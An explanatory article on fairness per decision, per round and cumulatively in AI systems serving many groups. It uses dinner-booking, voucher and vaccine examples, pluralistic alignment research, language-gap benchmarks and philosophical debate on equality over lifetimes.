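# Fairness over time and fairness per decision in AI systems that serve many groups

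## What does an AI system share out among the groups it serves?

An AI system that serves the public makes the same kinds of decision over and over, for people who differ in language, dialect, age, taste and politics. A group is a set of people who share a characteristic or preference and whose treatment by the system someone compares with that of others. A decision is one output of the system, such as one response from a chat assistant. A system can be fair in each decision or in the totals that groups receive over a long period, and it can achieve either without the other. Economists and voting theorists have worked on such problems for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

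What fairness requires depends a good deal on what the system hands out. Three cases are common: a scarce benefit that goes to one party at a time, a single decision that binds everyone, and separate answers that are better for some groups than for others.

### Scarce benefits, shared decisions and separate answers

Suppose an assistant runs a clinic's waiting list. Whenever an appointment opens up, it offers the slot to one patient, and the others go without. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, list other scarce benefits that one party can receive only if the others don't: affordable housing units that become available in phases, donations to food banks, and tasks that a platform assigns to workers.

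An assistant that schedules a team meeting has to pick one time for everyone. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train language models on conversations with a single user and judge success only by that user's wishes, while teams increasingly use the same models for several people who want different things. In their formal model, each user $i$ gets a utility $U_i(a)$ from an action $a$, and the assistant should choose the permitted action with the highest weighted sum $\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$. The weights $w_i$ come from outside the model, and most of the fairness problem is in deciding how to set them.

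Mathematically, the scarce benefit is a special case of the shared decision. In the construction from *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016), each appointment is a decision with one option per patient, and each option has value only to the patient who would get the appointment. The difference still matters in practice because a shared decision can please many people at once, while an appointment goes to only one patient.

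Most use of chat assistants fits neither description, because a good answer to an English speaker takes nothing away from a Zulu speaker. The answers can still differ in quality. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 language models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, using translations that medical experts checked. Average accuracy was 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The gap varied by model. For the five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between languages with plenty of digital text and languages with little was only 1.9 to 5.5 points, compared with 26.8 points for the open model Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models also do better. In the translation tests of *M-GATE* (2026), the average score rose over successive releases from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource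 languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The best recent models scored about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

Dialect can matter as much as language. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people carried out shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

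Treating groups identically doesn't remove such differences, and sometimes it produces them. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer, so that an application can accept confident answers and pass doubtful ones on. They set a confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold, only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were right, which is twice the error rate. Groups can also have equal access to a system but receive answers of different quality. In the career-advice prompts of *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), no model refused to help any identity group, and each model's answers were about the same length across groups, but their tone varied with the user's stated age and nationality.

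Unlike the other two cases, separate answers have no fixed total to divide, so a language with 1% of the users isn't owed 1% of the accuracy. The relevant comparison is between the levels of service that each person gets. Even then, equality alone is a poor target, because a developer could reach it by making the English answers worse.

### Ten people, ten dinners

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) starts with five friends who dine together every week, three of whom prefer French food and two Indian. A majority wants French every week, but eating French 60% of the time and Indian 40% looks fairer. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) puts an AI assistant in charge of the bookings. A slightly larger example shows more of the problem. An assistant books a weekly dinner for ten people over ten weeks. Six prefer French food, three Indian and one Thai. Each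 diner cares only about how many dinners are at the kind of restaurant they prefer.

If the assistant follows the majority each week, the totals are 10 French dinners, 0 Indian and 0 Thai.

It could instead draw lots each week, with a 60% chance of French, 30% of Indian and 10% of Thai. Over ten weeks, this gives an average of 6 French meals, 3 Indian and 1 Thai. But the diner who likes Thai food has a $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ chance of never getting it in those ten weeks. For the three who like Indian food, the chance is $0.7^{10}$, just under 3%. The totals come out at exactly 6, 3 and 1 only about one time in ten.

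A rota, with the weeks fixed in advance, gives exactly 6, 3 and 1.

A target of 6, 3 and 1 gives each taste a share in proportion to the number of people who hold it, but that may not be the right target. The three groups could instead get equal shares, which would be 3⅓ dinners each or, in whole dinners, something like 4, 3 and 3. Proportional shares treat the ten people alike, whereas equal shares treat the groups alike and so let the one Thai diner decide as many dinners as the three lovers of Indian food together. Both targets are coherent, and many disputes about fair treatment of groups are really about which one is meant.

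The weekly draw and the rota have the same target but meet it at different times. A standard holds ex ante if the chances satisfy it before a random choice, and ex post if the actual outcome does. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) uses a strict version of ex post fairness, under which every outcome the lottery could produce must meet the standard. It also describes the extreme case, a single draw whose winner takes everything. At the dinner table, that would mean drawing one person in week one and letting that person choose all ten restaurants. The expected totals are still 6, 3 and 1, as with the weekly draw, but the Thai diner now has a 90% chance of getting nothing. At the opposite extreme, the assistant could shuffle the rota's ten bookings. Before the shuffle, every week has a 60% chance of being French, 30% Indian and 10% Thai, and the total is still certain. The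 assistant can therefore leave each week to chance and still guarantee the total, at least while tastes don't change and everyone keeps coming.

### Envy, proportionality and welfare

Envy is how much more one party values what another has received than what it has received itself. Goldberg and colleagues write $i$'s envy of $j$ as $\max\{0,\ v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)\}$, where $A_i$ and $A_j$ are what the two have received so far and $v_i$ is the value that $i$ puts on each. An allocation is envy-free if envy is zero for every pair.

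Taken literally, envy is zero in the dinner example whatever the assistant books. If the Thai diner swapped places with a lover of French food, both would still be eating the same French dinner. Conitzer and colleagues make this point about a couple, Alice and Bob, who can't agree on a restaurant, and conclude that envy is a poor guide to shared decisions. Envy is more useful for judging how scarce benefits are divided. Suppose instead that the assistant has one meal voucher to give away each week, which everybody values equally. If ten people have received one voucher each, nobody envies anyone. If one person has collected three and another none, the second envies the first by three vouchers.

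Proportionality carries over to shared decisions. Conitzer and colleagues' version says that each of $n$ people should get at least $1/n$ of what they would get if they could dictate every decision. A dictator at this table would enjoy all ten dinners, so each person should enjoy at least one. The rota meets this requirement, but majority choice fails it for four of the ten people. The requirement is weak, because splitting the dinners 8, 1 and 1 also meets it. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) therefore adds a version for groups. If 30% of the table have identical preferences, they should like at least 30% of the outcomes. Only a 6, 3 and 1 split of the ten dinners meets this stronger requirement. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) applies the same idea to votes, so that a group with α% of the voters should be able to control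 the decisions in α% of the rounds. This generally requires voting rules that use past results.

Welfare measures give a whole schedule a single score, rather than setting a minimum, so that schedules can be ranked. The utilitarian measure is the sum of everybody's utilities. The worst-off measure, often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the utility of the person who has least. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the utilities. With $a$ French, $b$ Indian and $c$ Thai dinners, the sum is $6a + 3b + c$, the worst-off value is the smallest of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the product is $a^6 b^3 c$.

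| French, Indian, Thai | Utilitarian sum | Worst-off person | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 46 | 1 | 1,259,712 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 36 | 3 | 331,776 |

Each schedule scores highest on one measure. The sum is highest when every dinner is French, because moving a dinner from French to Thai pleases one person and disappoints six. The worst-off measure is highest when the groups get near-equal shares. The product is highest when the groups get 6, 3 and 1 dinners. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of dinners the groups get, the ratios $6/a$, $3/b$ and $1/c$ must be equal at the maximum, so each group's number of dinners is proportional to its size.

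Much of this depends on counting people rather than groups. If the three groups are the parties, the Nash product becomes $abc$, which is 36 for 4, 3 and 3 and 18 for 6, 3 and 1, and the sum is always 10. Switching from people to groups barely affects the worst-off measure. Aziz and colleagues object to this measure because it treats a crowd of like-minded people as one person. They think this is reasonable when a club has to give all its members some important training, but wrong when a city divides a budget or a broadcaster divides its airtime.

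The choice of restaurant also depends on whether we score each week separately or the total over all weeks. In any single week somebody gets nothing, so the worst-off value and the Nash product are both zero for every restaurant in town, and neither helps the assistant choose. The sum does differ between restaurants, and it is highest for French. An assistant that maximises the equally weighted sum each week, following Yang and colleagues' formula with equal weights, ends up at 10, 0 and 0, even though no single choice looks unreasonable on its own.

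### Pluralism in a model's answers

An AI system booking a restaurant has to choose one, but it can mention three in a written answer. Pluralistic alignment aims to make an AI system reflect the differing values of many people rather than a single average. This matters because the usual way of training models on human feedback fits them to averaged preferences and treats disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible forms of pluralism.

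An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public regards as acceptable. If asked where the ten should eat, the model would describe the case for French, Indian and Thai. One response is enough to judge whether it does this, provided that somebody has settled which answers are reasonable. A badly drawn list leads to false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) later trained a single small model directly for this property, where an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to merge their answers.

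A steerably pluralistic model adapts to a perspective that the user or developer states. For example, it recommends Thai food when told to answer for the Thai diner. An evaluator can check a single response against the requested perspective. One failure counts against the model, but one success shows only that it can adopt that particular perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, in which a model adapts to one user's values, as a case of steering. Steering works well when each person gets a separate answer, but it helps less when ten people who want three different things have to share a meal.

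A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. For the dinners, it recommends French 60% of the time, Indian 30% and Thai 10%. A single response can't show whether a model does this, because a pluralistic model and one that always recommends French are both likely to say French when asked once. If asked ten times, the pluralistic model would say French every time with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so ten French answers in a row would be strong evidence that a model isn't distributionally pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic.

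Distributional pluralism works like the weekly draw. Klassen and colleagues note that if a subgroup makes up n% of the population, then in expectation n% of the responses will suit it. Because this holds only in expectation, the Thai diner's 35% risk of ten wrong dinners remains. They propose temporal pluralism, in which a system reflects different people's values at different times, partly because a more deliberate scheme such as turn-taking may do better than matching frequencies alone. Sorensen and colleagues raise two further difficulties with matching a population. The model will often express a common opinion even if it is harmful, unless developers also restrict the model to reasonable answers. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match, and the choice is not obvious for a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

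## What exactly is equalised per response, per round or cumulatively?

Write $u(g,t)$ for the benefit that group $g$ gets from decision $t$. The benefit might be a meal voucher, a dinner of the preferred kind, or the quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With two groups, $A$ and $B$, the gap at decision $t$ is $d_t = u(A,t) - u(B,t)$. All three kinds of fairness limit this gap, and they differ in how many gaps we add together before checking the result:

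- Per decision: $|d_t| \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$.
- Per round: $\left|\sum_{t \in R} d_t\right| \le \varepsilon$ for every round $R$, with the count starting again from zero each time.
- Cumulatively: $|D_t| \le \varepsilon$, where $D_t = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_t$ is the gap between the running totals.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is zero if the standard is exact equality. The per-round condition is the same as the per-decision condition if every round contains one decision, and the same as comparing totals at the end if a single round covers the system's whole lifetime.

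The cumulative condition can apply either only at the end or after every decision. The second version is called anytime fairness. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) draw the same distinctions in *Temporal Fair Division* for goods that arrive over several days, calling the standards "per day", "overall" and "up to each day". Fairness up to each day is stronger than fairness overall, because it includes fairness up to the last day, which covers all the goods.

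An assistant's response usually goes to one person, so it isn't obvious how much the other group benefits from it. If the assistant gives someone a voucher, the other group's benefit is zero. If it answers each person separately, it is more useful to compare each answer with the one a member of the other group would have got to the same request. Sums also need adjusting, because a group that sends more requests gets a higher total even if its answers are no better. The sensible cumulative measure is then the average quality of the answers to each group's own requests.

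### Same decisions, different verdicts

Suppose a system gives out one voucher a week, to group $A$ in odd weeks and to group $B$ in even weeks. Each decision is as unequal as it can be, but the cumulative totals are equal after any even number of weeks and never differ by more than one voucher. Whether the groups get equal amounts per round depends on the length of the round. In every two-week round each group gets one voucher, but in every three-week round one group gets two and the other gets one.

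The opposite happens when a small advantage always falls on the same side. If answers to group $A$ are better by 0.02 each time, every response is within a tolerance of 0.05. But after 10,000 responses to each group, the totals are 200 units apart, which is the difference between 200 perfect answers and 200 worthless ones. In general, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ per decision allows a total gap of up to $\varepsilon T$ after $T$ decisions. To keep the total gap within 10 units over 10,000 decisions, the tolerance would have to be 0.001, and nobody can grade a single answer that finely. How much the 200 units matter depends on who bears the loss. If 10,000 people each lose 0.02, probably none of them notices, but a person who uses the system every day for years loses much more.

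Equal decisions can also produce unequal averages when the groups ask for different things. Suppose both groups get quality 0.9 on easy requests and 0.5 on hard ones. If 80% of group $A$'s requests are easy, its average is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. If only 20% of group $B$'s requests are easy, its average is 0.58. An evaluator who sends identical requests on behalf of both groups will find no difference. Whether the gap is unfair depends on why the requests are hard. Some questions are hard for everybody, but others are hard only because the developer collected little data on the subjects that group $B$ asks about.

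*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme case. A bank first turns down all its applicants, 1 blue and 100 red. It then approves all its applicants in the next step, 100 blue and 1 red. The two groups have equal approval rates at each step, but over both steps the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

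Xu and colleagues therefore add up first and divide afterwards, comparing each group's total approvals per applicant. Much of the earlier work did the reverse. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a line of research that calculates a group measure, such as the approval rate, at each step and then adds up the results over time. This method finds no bias in the bank example. It also gives the bank a strange incentive to approve red applicants when hardly any are applying. If the bank had instead given its one red approval to one of the 100 red applicants at the first step, the red group's total would be the same, but the gap in rates at the second step would be 100 percentage points.

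Some of these methods square each step's gap before adding. Squared gaps can't cancel out, so the sum is zero only if the gap is zero at every step. This makes it a per-decision standard, even though it sums over time, and the alternating vouchers would fail it badly.

Search rankings can often be fair only in total, because somebody has to come first in each one. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's in a Query* that if everyone on a list is equally relevant but those at the top get more attention from readers, no single ranking gives everyone the attention they merit. *Equity of Attention* (2018), an earlier proposal, addresses this by requiring each person's cumulative attention over many rankings to be proportional to their cumulative relevance.

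Totals like these make sense only if the things being added are alike. Suppose two equally relevant dentists each rank first once, one in a search for good dentists and the other in a search for dentists with complaints against them. They get equal attention, but one gains patients and the other loses them. Balagopalan and colleagues call this risk fairwashing and correct for it by accounting for whether a query is positive or negative.

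The choice of standard changes what a system does, as well as how it scores. *SCALES* (2022) simulated a decision-maker who subsidises health care for two people over ten steps. Limiting the difference in their benefits at every step led to a different policy from limiting the average difference.

### When equal decisions guarantee equal totals

Fairness in each round carries over to the total if values are additive, meaning that a collection is worth the sum of its items. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) shows that envy-freeness in every round then implies envy-freeness overall, and that the same is true of proportionality. If $v_i(A_i^t) \ge v_i(A_j^t)$ in every round $t$, where $A_i^t$ is what party $i$ receives in that round, then adding the inequalities gives $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for the totals. Fairness overall does not imply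 fairness in every round, and the paper's counterexample is the alternating voucher.

Additivity is a restrictive assumption. Suppose one person gets a left glove in the first round and a right glove in the second, while another gets a left glove in each. If a left glove and a right glove are worth the same on their own, both rounds are equal, but only the first person ends up with a pair. The result also requires exact fairness in each round, as the 0.02 advantage shows. It requires comparing the groups' whole shares too, since the easy and hard requests show that matching requests one by one isn't enough.

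Exact fairness is often impossible when goods can't be split, so much of the literature uses a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. It allows one party to envy another as long as the envy would disappear if we ignored one item in the other's collection. Allocations that meet EF1 in each round may not meet it cumulatively. If the same person gets the only voucher every day, each day passes EF1, but after 30 days the other person is 30 vouchers behind, and ignoring one voucher would not remove the envy.

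Cookson and colleagues study what a planner who knows the future can guarantee both daily and cumulatively. For two parties, some allocation always satisfies EF1 on each day and in the running total up to each day. With more than two parties, EF1 in the running total may be impossible, even without requiring fairness on each day. The planner can still always achieve EF1 on each day and a weaker guarantee overall, under which each party would reach its proportional share if given at most one extra item.

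A limit on the running gap also limits the gap in each decision. Since $d_t = D_t - D_{t-1}$, if the running gap never exceeds $\varepsilon$, no single gap exceeds $2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, anytime fairness and per-decision fairness are therefore the same. A check made only at the end does not limit single gaps in this way.

A schedule is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other schedule would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Igarashi and colleagues show that a schedule that is Pareto-optimal overall is also Pareto-optimal in every round, but the reverse doesn't always hold. In their example, two people share two items in each of four rounds. The first person values the items at 4 and 5, and the second values them at 3 and 9. If each person takes both items for two rounds, their totals are 18 and 24, and no single round can be improved without hurting somebody.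 But if the first person takes the first item every round and the second item once, and the second person takes the second item in the other three rounds, their totals rise to 21 and 27. Checking each round separately would miss this improvement.

### What to measure, when to assess it and how to score it

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, fit these choices into a fairness scheme with three parts, $\langle U, W_{\mathrm{ex}}, B \rangle$. The status function $U$ takes the history so far, $\tau_t$, and returns a number for each party that measures how well it has done. The filter $B$ picks out the times at which fairness counts, by returning 1 at those times and 0 at all others. The extended aggregation function $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ turns the parties' statuses at the chosen times $t_1, \dots, t_k$ into one score:

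$$W_{\mathrm{ex}}\big(U(\tau_{t_1}), U(\tau_{t_2}), \dots, U(\tau_{t_k})\big).$$

Their example is a programme that distributes 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries in four monthly shipments. Under an economical schedule, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. Under an even schedule, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. The running totals, in thousands of doses, are as follows:

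| End of month | Economical schedule: A, B | Gap | Even schedule: A, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 0 | 20 | 10, 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 40, 0 | 40 | 20, 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40, 20 | 20 | 30, 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 40, 40 | 0 | 40, 40 | 0 |

Long-term fairness uses only the final status, so it rates the two schedules equally. Periodic fairness uses the status after every $p$ steps. If the programme is assessed every two months, the economical schedule shows a gap of 40,000 doses at the first assessment and none at the second. Anytime fairness is periodic fairness with a period of one step, here one month. Bounded fairness lets the filter depend on some property of the process itself, such as the delivery of each further million doses. The even schedule looks fairer on every definition that counts the earlier months, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest that it may seem fairer to the countries too, since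 early vaccination prevents illness.

In this example $U$ counts every dose since the start, so even a monthly assessment compares cumulative totals. Fairness per round needs a $U$ that resets to zero at the start of each round, and fairness per decision needs one that records only the latest benefit. On the economical schedule with two-month rounds, country A is 40,000 doses ahead in one round and 40,000 behind in the next, so both rounds fail a per-round assessment even though the cumulative totals are equal.

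A cumulative standard can't be checked from the present state alone, because two programmes with the same current stock may have treated countries very differently in the past. A system that must meet such a standard therefore needs some record of the past, and designing that record is a separate problem for learning algorithms. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took account of what the programme had already allocated.

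### Adding up over people or over time first

A fairness score combines outcomes across people and over time into one number, and the order of these two steps can matter unless both are sums. Suppose the score tracks the worse-off group, and one voucher a week alternates between two groups for ten weeks. If we take the smaller benefit each week and then add up the weeks, the score is zero, because each week one group gets nothing. If we add up each group's vouchers first and then take the smaller total, the score is five.

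Alamdari and colleagues call a score "timepoint-first" if it combines people's results at each time into one number and then combines those numbers over time. Such a score can hide who was behind. Suppose the vaccine programme sends 20,000 doses a month to one country at a time, in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. In both cases, the gaps between the countries' running totals at the end of each month are 20,000, 0, 20,000 and 0, so any score based only on those gaps is the same. But in the first order country A is ahead every time there is a gap, whereas in the second each country is ahead once.

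To capture this, Alamdari and colleagues also add up, for each party separately, how far it is above or below the average at each time. In thousands of doses, country A's differences are 10, 0, 10 and 0 for the order A, B, A, B, which add up to 20. For A, B, B, A they are 10, 0, −10 and 0, which add up to zero. On the original economical schedule they add up to 40. This measure also has a limitation, since it gives A, B, B, A the same perfect score as the even schedule, although one country is behind at the end of month 1 and the other at the end of month 3. Someone who thinks that being ahead later makes up for being behind earlier will see no problem with that.

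### Temporal pluralism

Klassen and colleagues use the same scheme to define a score for temporal pluralism. Here the status function measures how well the system has served each person's preferences. In their restaurant example, $U$ counts how often each friend has been to the kind of restaurant they like, and $B$ selects every tenth dinner as an assessment time. The score is the Nash product of everyone's counts at those times, as if each person at each assessment were a separate individual.

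For the ten diners, this rewards spreading the minority dinners out. A rota that repeats 6 French, 3 Indian and 1 Thai dinners every ten weeks reaches totals of 12, 6 and 2 after 20 weeks. An assistant that books 8, 1 and 1 in the first ten weeks and 4, 5 and 1 in the next ten reaches the same totals. But at week 10 the product is 1,259,712 for the rota and 262,144 for the other schedule, so the rota's overall score is nearly five times as high. An assistant that began with ten French dinners would score zero overall, whatever it booked afterwards.

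Assessing fairness more often isn't always better. The Nash product is always zero after a single dinner, so an anytime version of this score is zero for every schedule. Klassen and colleagues note that a high anytime score may be impossible, depending on how the scheme aggregates. They suggest periodic assessment for cases like a robot delivering goods to a group of people, some of whom will seem neglected until it finishes its round.

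Distributional pluralism, by contrast, is a condition on a model's probabilities. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $P_M$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ to question $x$ from the model and from people in the reference context $g$. Earlier answers don't appear in the formula. A model that draws afresh each week and has recommended French food nine times running is still 60% likely to recommend it again, so it meets the target only on average.

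Temporal pluralism concerns the sequence that actually happened, and a completely predictable system can achieve it. The rota does, but it fails distributional pluralism every week because it gives that week's answer with certainty. Temporal pluralism requires a measure of how satisfied each person has been so far, while distributional pluralism requires data on how often people would give each answer. Sorensen and colleagues warn that for many open-ended questions these frequencies may not exist.

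### Comparing each decision with the past

None of these totals addresses how a company can fairly change its prices or salaries over time. If it compares groups only within each period, it can raise everyone's price overnight, and today's customers may reasonably complain that yesterday's paid less. If it requires fairness between all periods, past and future, it often cannot change them at all. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) proposes an intermediate rule, under which a decision must be fair compared with every decision up to that moment, but not with later ones.

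When a higher $x$ is better for the person who receives it, one version of the condition is

$$x_{i,t} \ge x_{j,t'} - s(i,j) \quad \text{for all groups } i, j \text{ and all times } t' \le t.$$

Here $s(i,j)$ is the disadvantage that the rules allow group $i$ relative to group $j$, and it is zero when a group is compared with itself. For example, if the rules allow no salary disadvantage between men and women, women's average salary in 2022 must be at least as high as men's in 2022 or any earlier year, and vice versa. Men's average in 2020 needn't match women's in 2022, so both averages can rise over time, but they must be equal within each year.

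Under this rule, what a group receives can never get worse. A seller searching for the most profitable price must therefore start high and lower it carefully, because raising it again would break the rule. Salem and colleagues design an algorithm that does this for two groups. Under certain assumptions about the shape of the revenue curve, its total loss compared with the best fair prices grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ periods, which is about the slowest growth any algorithm can achieve even without the fairness rule.

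The rule would allow a new version of an assistant's model to raise answer quality from 0.7 to 0.8 for both groups at once, although earlier users got worse answers. If only group $A$ got the improvement, group $B$ could complain immediately, unless the permitted disadvantage was at least 0.1. The rule compares levels, not totals, so it doesn't compensate for past disadvantages. Alternating vouchers break it every week, but a constant advantage of 0.02 can continue forever if the permitted disadvantage is at least that large.

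### Does fairness at every step cost anything?

*Honor Among Bandits* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) proves that, in its model, requiring fairness at every step doesn't lower total welfare compared with requiring it only at the end, provided that fairness means envy-freeness in expectation. The stricter rule could easily have lowered welfare, because it leaves the system fewer options.

The model resembles a food bank. Items arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must immediately give each one to one of $n$ players. Each item has one of finitely many types, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each player's value for an item is also drawn independently, with a mean that depends only on the player and the type. Values are additive, and for this theorem the algorithm is given all the means. Before each item arrives, the algorithm sets, for every type, the probability that each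 player will get an item of that type. The step is envy-free in expectation if no player's expected value would be higher with another player's probabilities.

The proof starts with any algorithm that is envy-free in expectation only at the end. It averages the algorithm's allocation probabilities over all steps and all possible histories, then uses those averages at every step. Because the distribution of items never changes, each player's expected total stays the same, and so does the expected value each player puts on what the others receive. The new algorithm is therefore still envy-free in expectation at the end, and because its steps are identical, it is envy-free in expectation at every step too. For example, an algorithm that gave the first half of the items to one player and the second half to another would become one that tosses a coin for each item. Procaccia and colleagues obtain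 an equivalent result for proportionality.

The result depends on every step looking the same in advance. Suppose instead that two items arrive in a known order. The first is worth 1 to Ann and 0.1 to Ben, and the second is worth 0.1 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If each gets the item they value more, total welfare is 2 and neither envies the other at the end. Envy-freeness in expectation at each step would give Ann and Ben an equal chance at each item, because both place some value on it, and expected welfare would fall to 1.1.

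If the same two types arrived at random, as in the model, Ann could get every item of the first type and Ben every item of the second. The model allows this because the players compare their chances before they know which type is coming. Once an item of the first type has arrived, Ben has no chance of getting it.

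## Can a later gain make up for an earlier loss?

In that model, the item Ben gets later cancels out the one he missed. Every cumulative standard relies on this kind of cancelling. It is easy to accept for meal vouchers, but much harder when someone missed a promotion or a correct diagnosis. Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about when a later gain can legitimately make up for an earlier loss, though they mostly discuss human lives rather than the decisions of a system.

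### Whole lives or stages of lives

The usual view is that equality concerns complete lives. On this view, a student with a low income isn't poor in the sense that matters if she'll earn well for the next forty years. In 1991 the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that egalitarians should care about the prospective quality of people's "lives as a whole, from birth to death". Dennis McKerlie had already objected to this view in *Equality and Time* (1989), because under it even a severe inequality doesn't count if it later reverses.

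*Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) illustrates the objection with lives of four equal stages. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 10 in each of the first two stages and 0 in the last two, and Ben has the reverse. The table compares this case with one in which they are equal at every stage and one in which they never swap.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap between lifetime totals | Sum of the gaps at each stage |
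|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 40 |
| No swap | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 40 |

If only complete lives count, the swap is as equal as having equal shares throughout. McKerlie called this "changing places egalitarianism". Larry Temkin argued in *Inequality* (1993) that a complete-lives egalitarian has no objection to any treatment, however harsh or perverse, as long as people exchange roles and end up with equal shares.

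McKerlie's alternative measures the inequality between people at each moment and adds it up over time. The swap then scores 40, which seems right to anyone who finds the swap disturbing. But the bottom row also scores 40, even though Ben has nothing for his entire life in that case. Surely it is better for two people to take turns at hardship than for one of them to bear all of it, and a sum of the gaps at each stage doesn't reflect this.

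The disagreement affects how to distribute what is left halfway through. Suppose that after two stages Ann has 20 units, Ben has 0, and 20 remain. A complete-lives egalitarian would give them all to Ben. Someone who minimises the gap at each stage would split them equally, so Ann would finish with 30 and Ben with 10. McKerlie accepted that such a view would not compensate for past inequality. A per-decision standard for an AI system would also leave the old gap in place, since the system would treat Ann and Ben alike from now on.

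Michael Huemer argues in *Non-Egalitarianism* (2003) that these conflicts undermine equality as an ideal altogether. Applied to the table, his argument begins with the claim that spreading one person's welfare evenly over a life is neither better nor worse in itself, so the steady case is as good as the swap. In both the swap and the no-swap case, each half of the history has one person at 10 and one at 0, and it shouldn't matter which of them is Ann. If a history's value is the sum of its halves' values, those two cases are also equally good. Steady equality is therefore no better than Ben having nothing for life.

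Most people will want to reject that conclusion. A complete-lives egalitarian can deny that each period's fairness is independent of the others, so that we may not value each half separately and then add. On this view, whether Ben should be ahead in the second half depends on who was ahead in the first. A stage-by-stage egalitarian can instead deny that a swap repairs everything. No one who rejects the conclusion can accept both claims. Designers of fairness scores face the same choice when they decide whether to combine results first across people or first over time.

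Inequality also may not be what bothers us about the swap. If we add 100 to every number, Ann has 110, 110, 100, 100 and Ben has 100, 100, 110, 110. The gaps are the same size, but it is hard to get upset about them. This suggests that much of the discomfort comes from somebody being at zero. Klemens Kappel concluded in 1997 that priority for the worse off matters, rather than equality as such. A guaranteed minimum at every stage would also deal with the worst cases, and totals could then govern whatever lies above the minimum. Hardship may not explain all of the discomfort, though, because having power over someone later doesn't obviously make up for having been in their power before. Galanis and Veneziani mention an economy in which everyone is exploited for an equal amount of time and then changes roles, and they doubt that this would make it just.

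A third option for people who start at different times is to compare the same stage of each life, such as one person's youth with another's. Suppose everyone's welfare goes 1, 2, 3, 4 over a lifetime. At any moment the old have 4 and the young have 1, but everyone has 1 in youth. Similarly, when an assistant gradually learns its users' preferences, new users get worse answers than long-standing users, who got equally bad answers in their first month.

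Galanis and Veneziani think equality between corresponding stages is the best target, which guarantees equal totals and rules out changing places. They reject simultaneous comparison as a target, partly because moving one person's birth date by a few months can change the verdict. They also imagine a nuclear plant that makes each generation richer until it explodes and leaves everyone with nothing from then on. People alive at the same time are always equal in this example, so someone who compares only contemporaries would have no egalitarian objection to building the plant.

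This argument is about which distribution to aim for when starting afresh, but most systems that need a fairness standard already have a history. Temkin held that, for judging existing inequalities, each of the three views is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. Galanis and Veneziani don't claim to have settled that question.

### Lotteries and taking turns

A lottery can give people a fair chance before any later gain arrives. The economist Peter Diamond made this point in 1967, in a comment on utilitarian theories of welfare. Suppose there is one voucher, worth 1 to either Ann or Ben. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it both produce an expected total of 1, so a planner who only adds up expected utilities has no reason to prefer either. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

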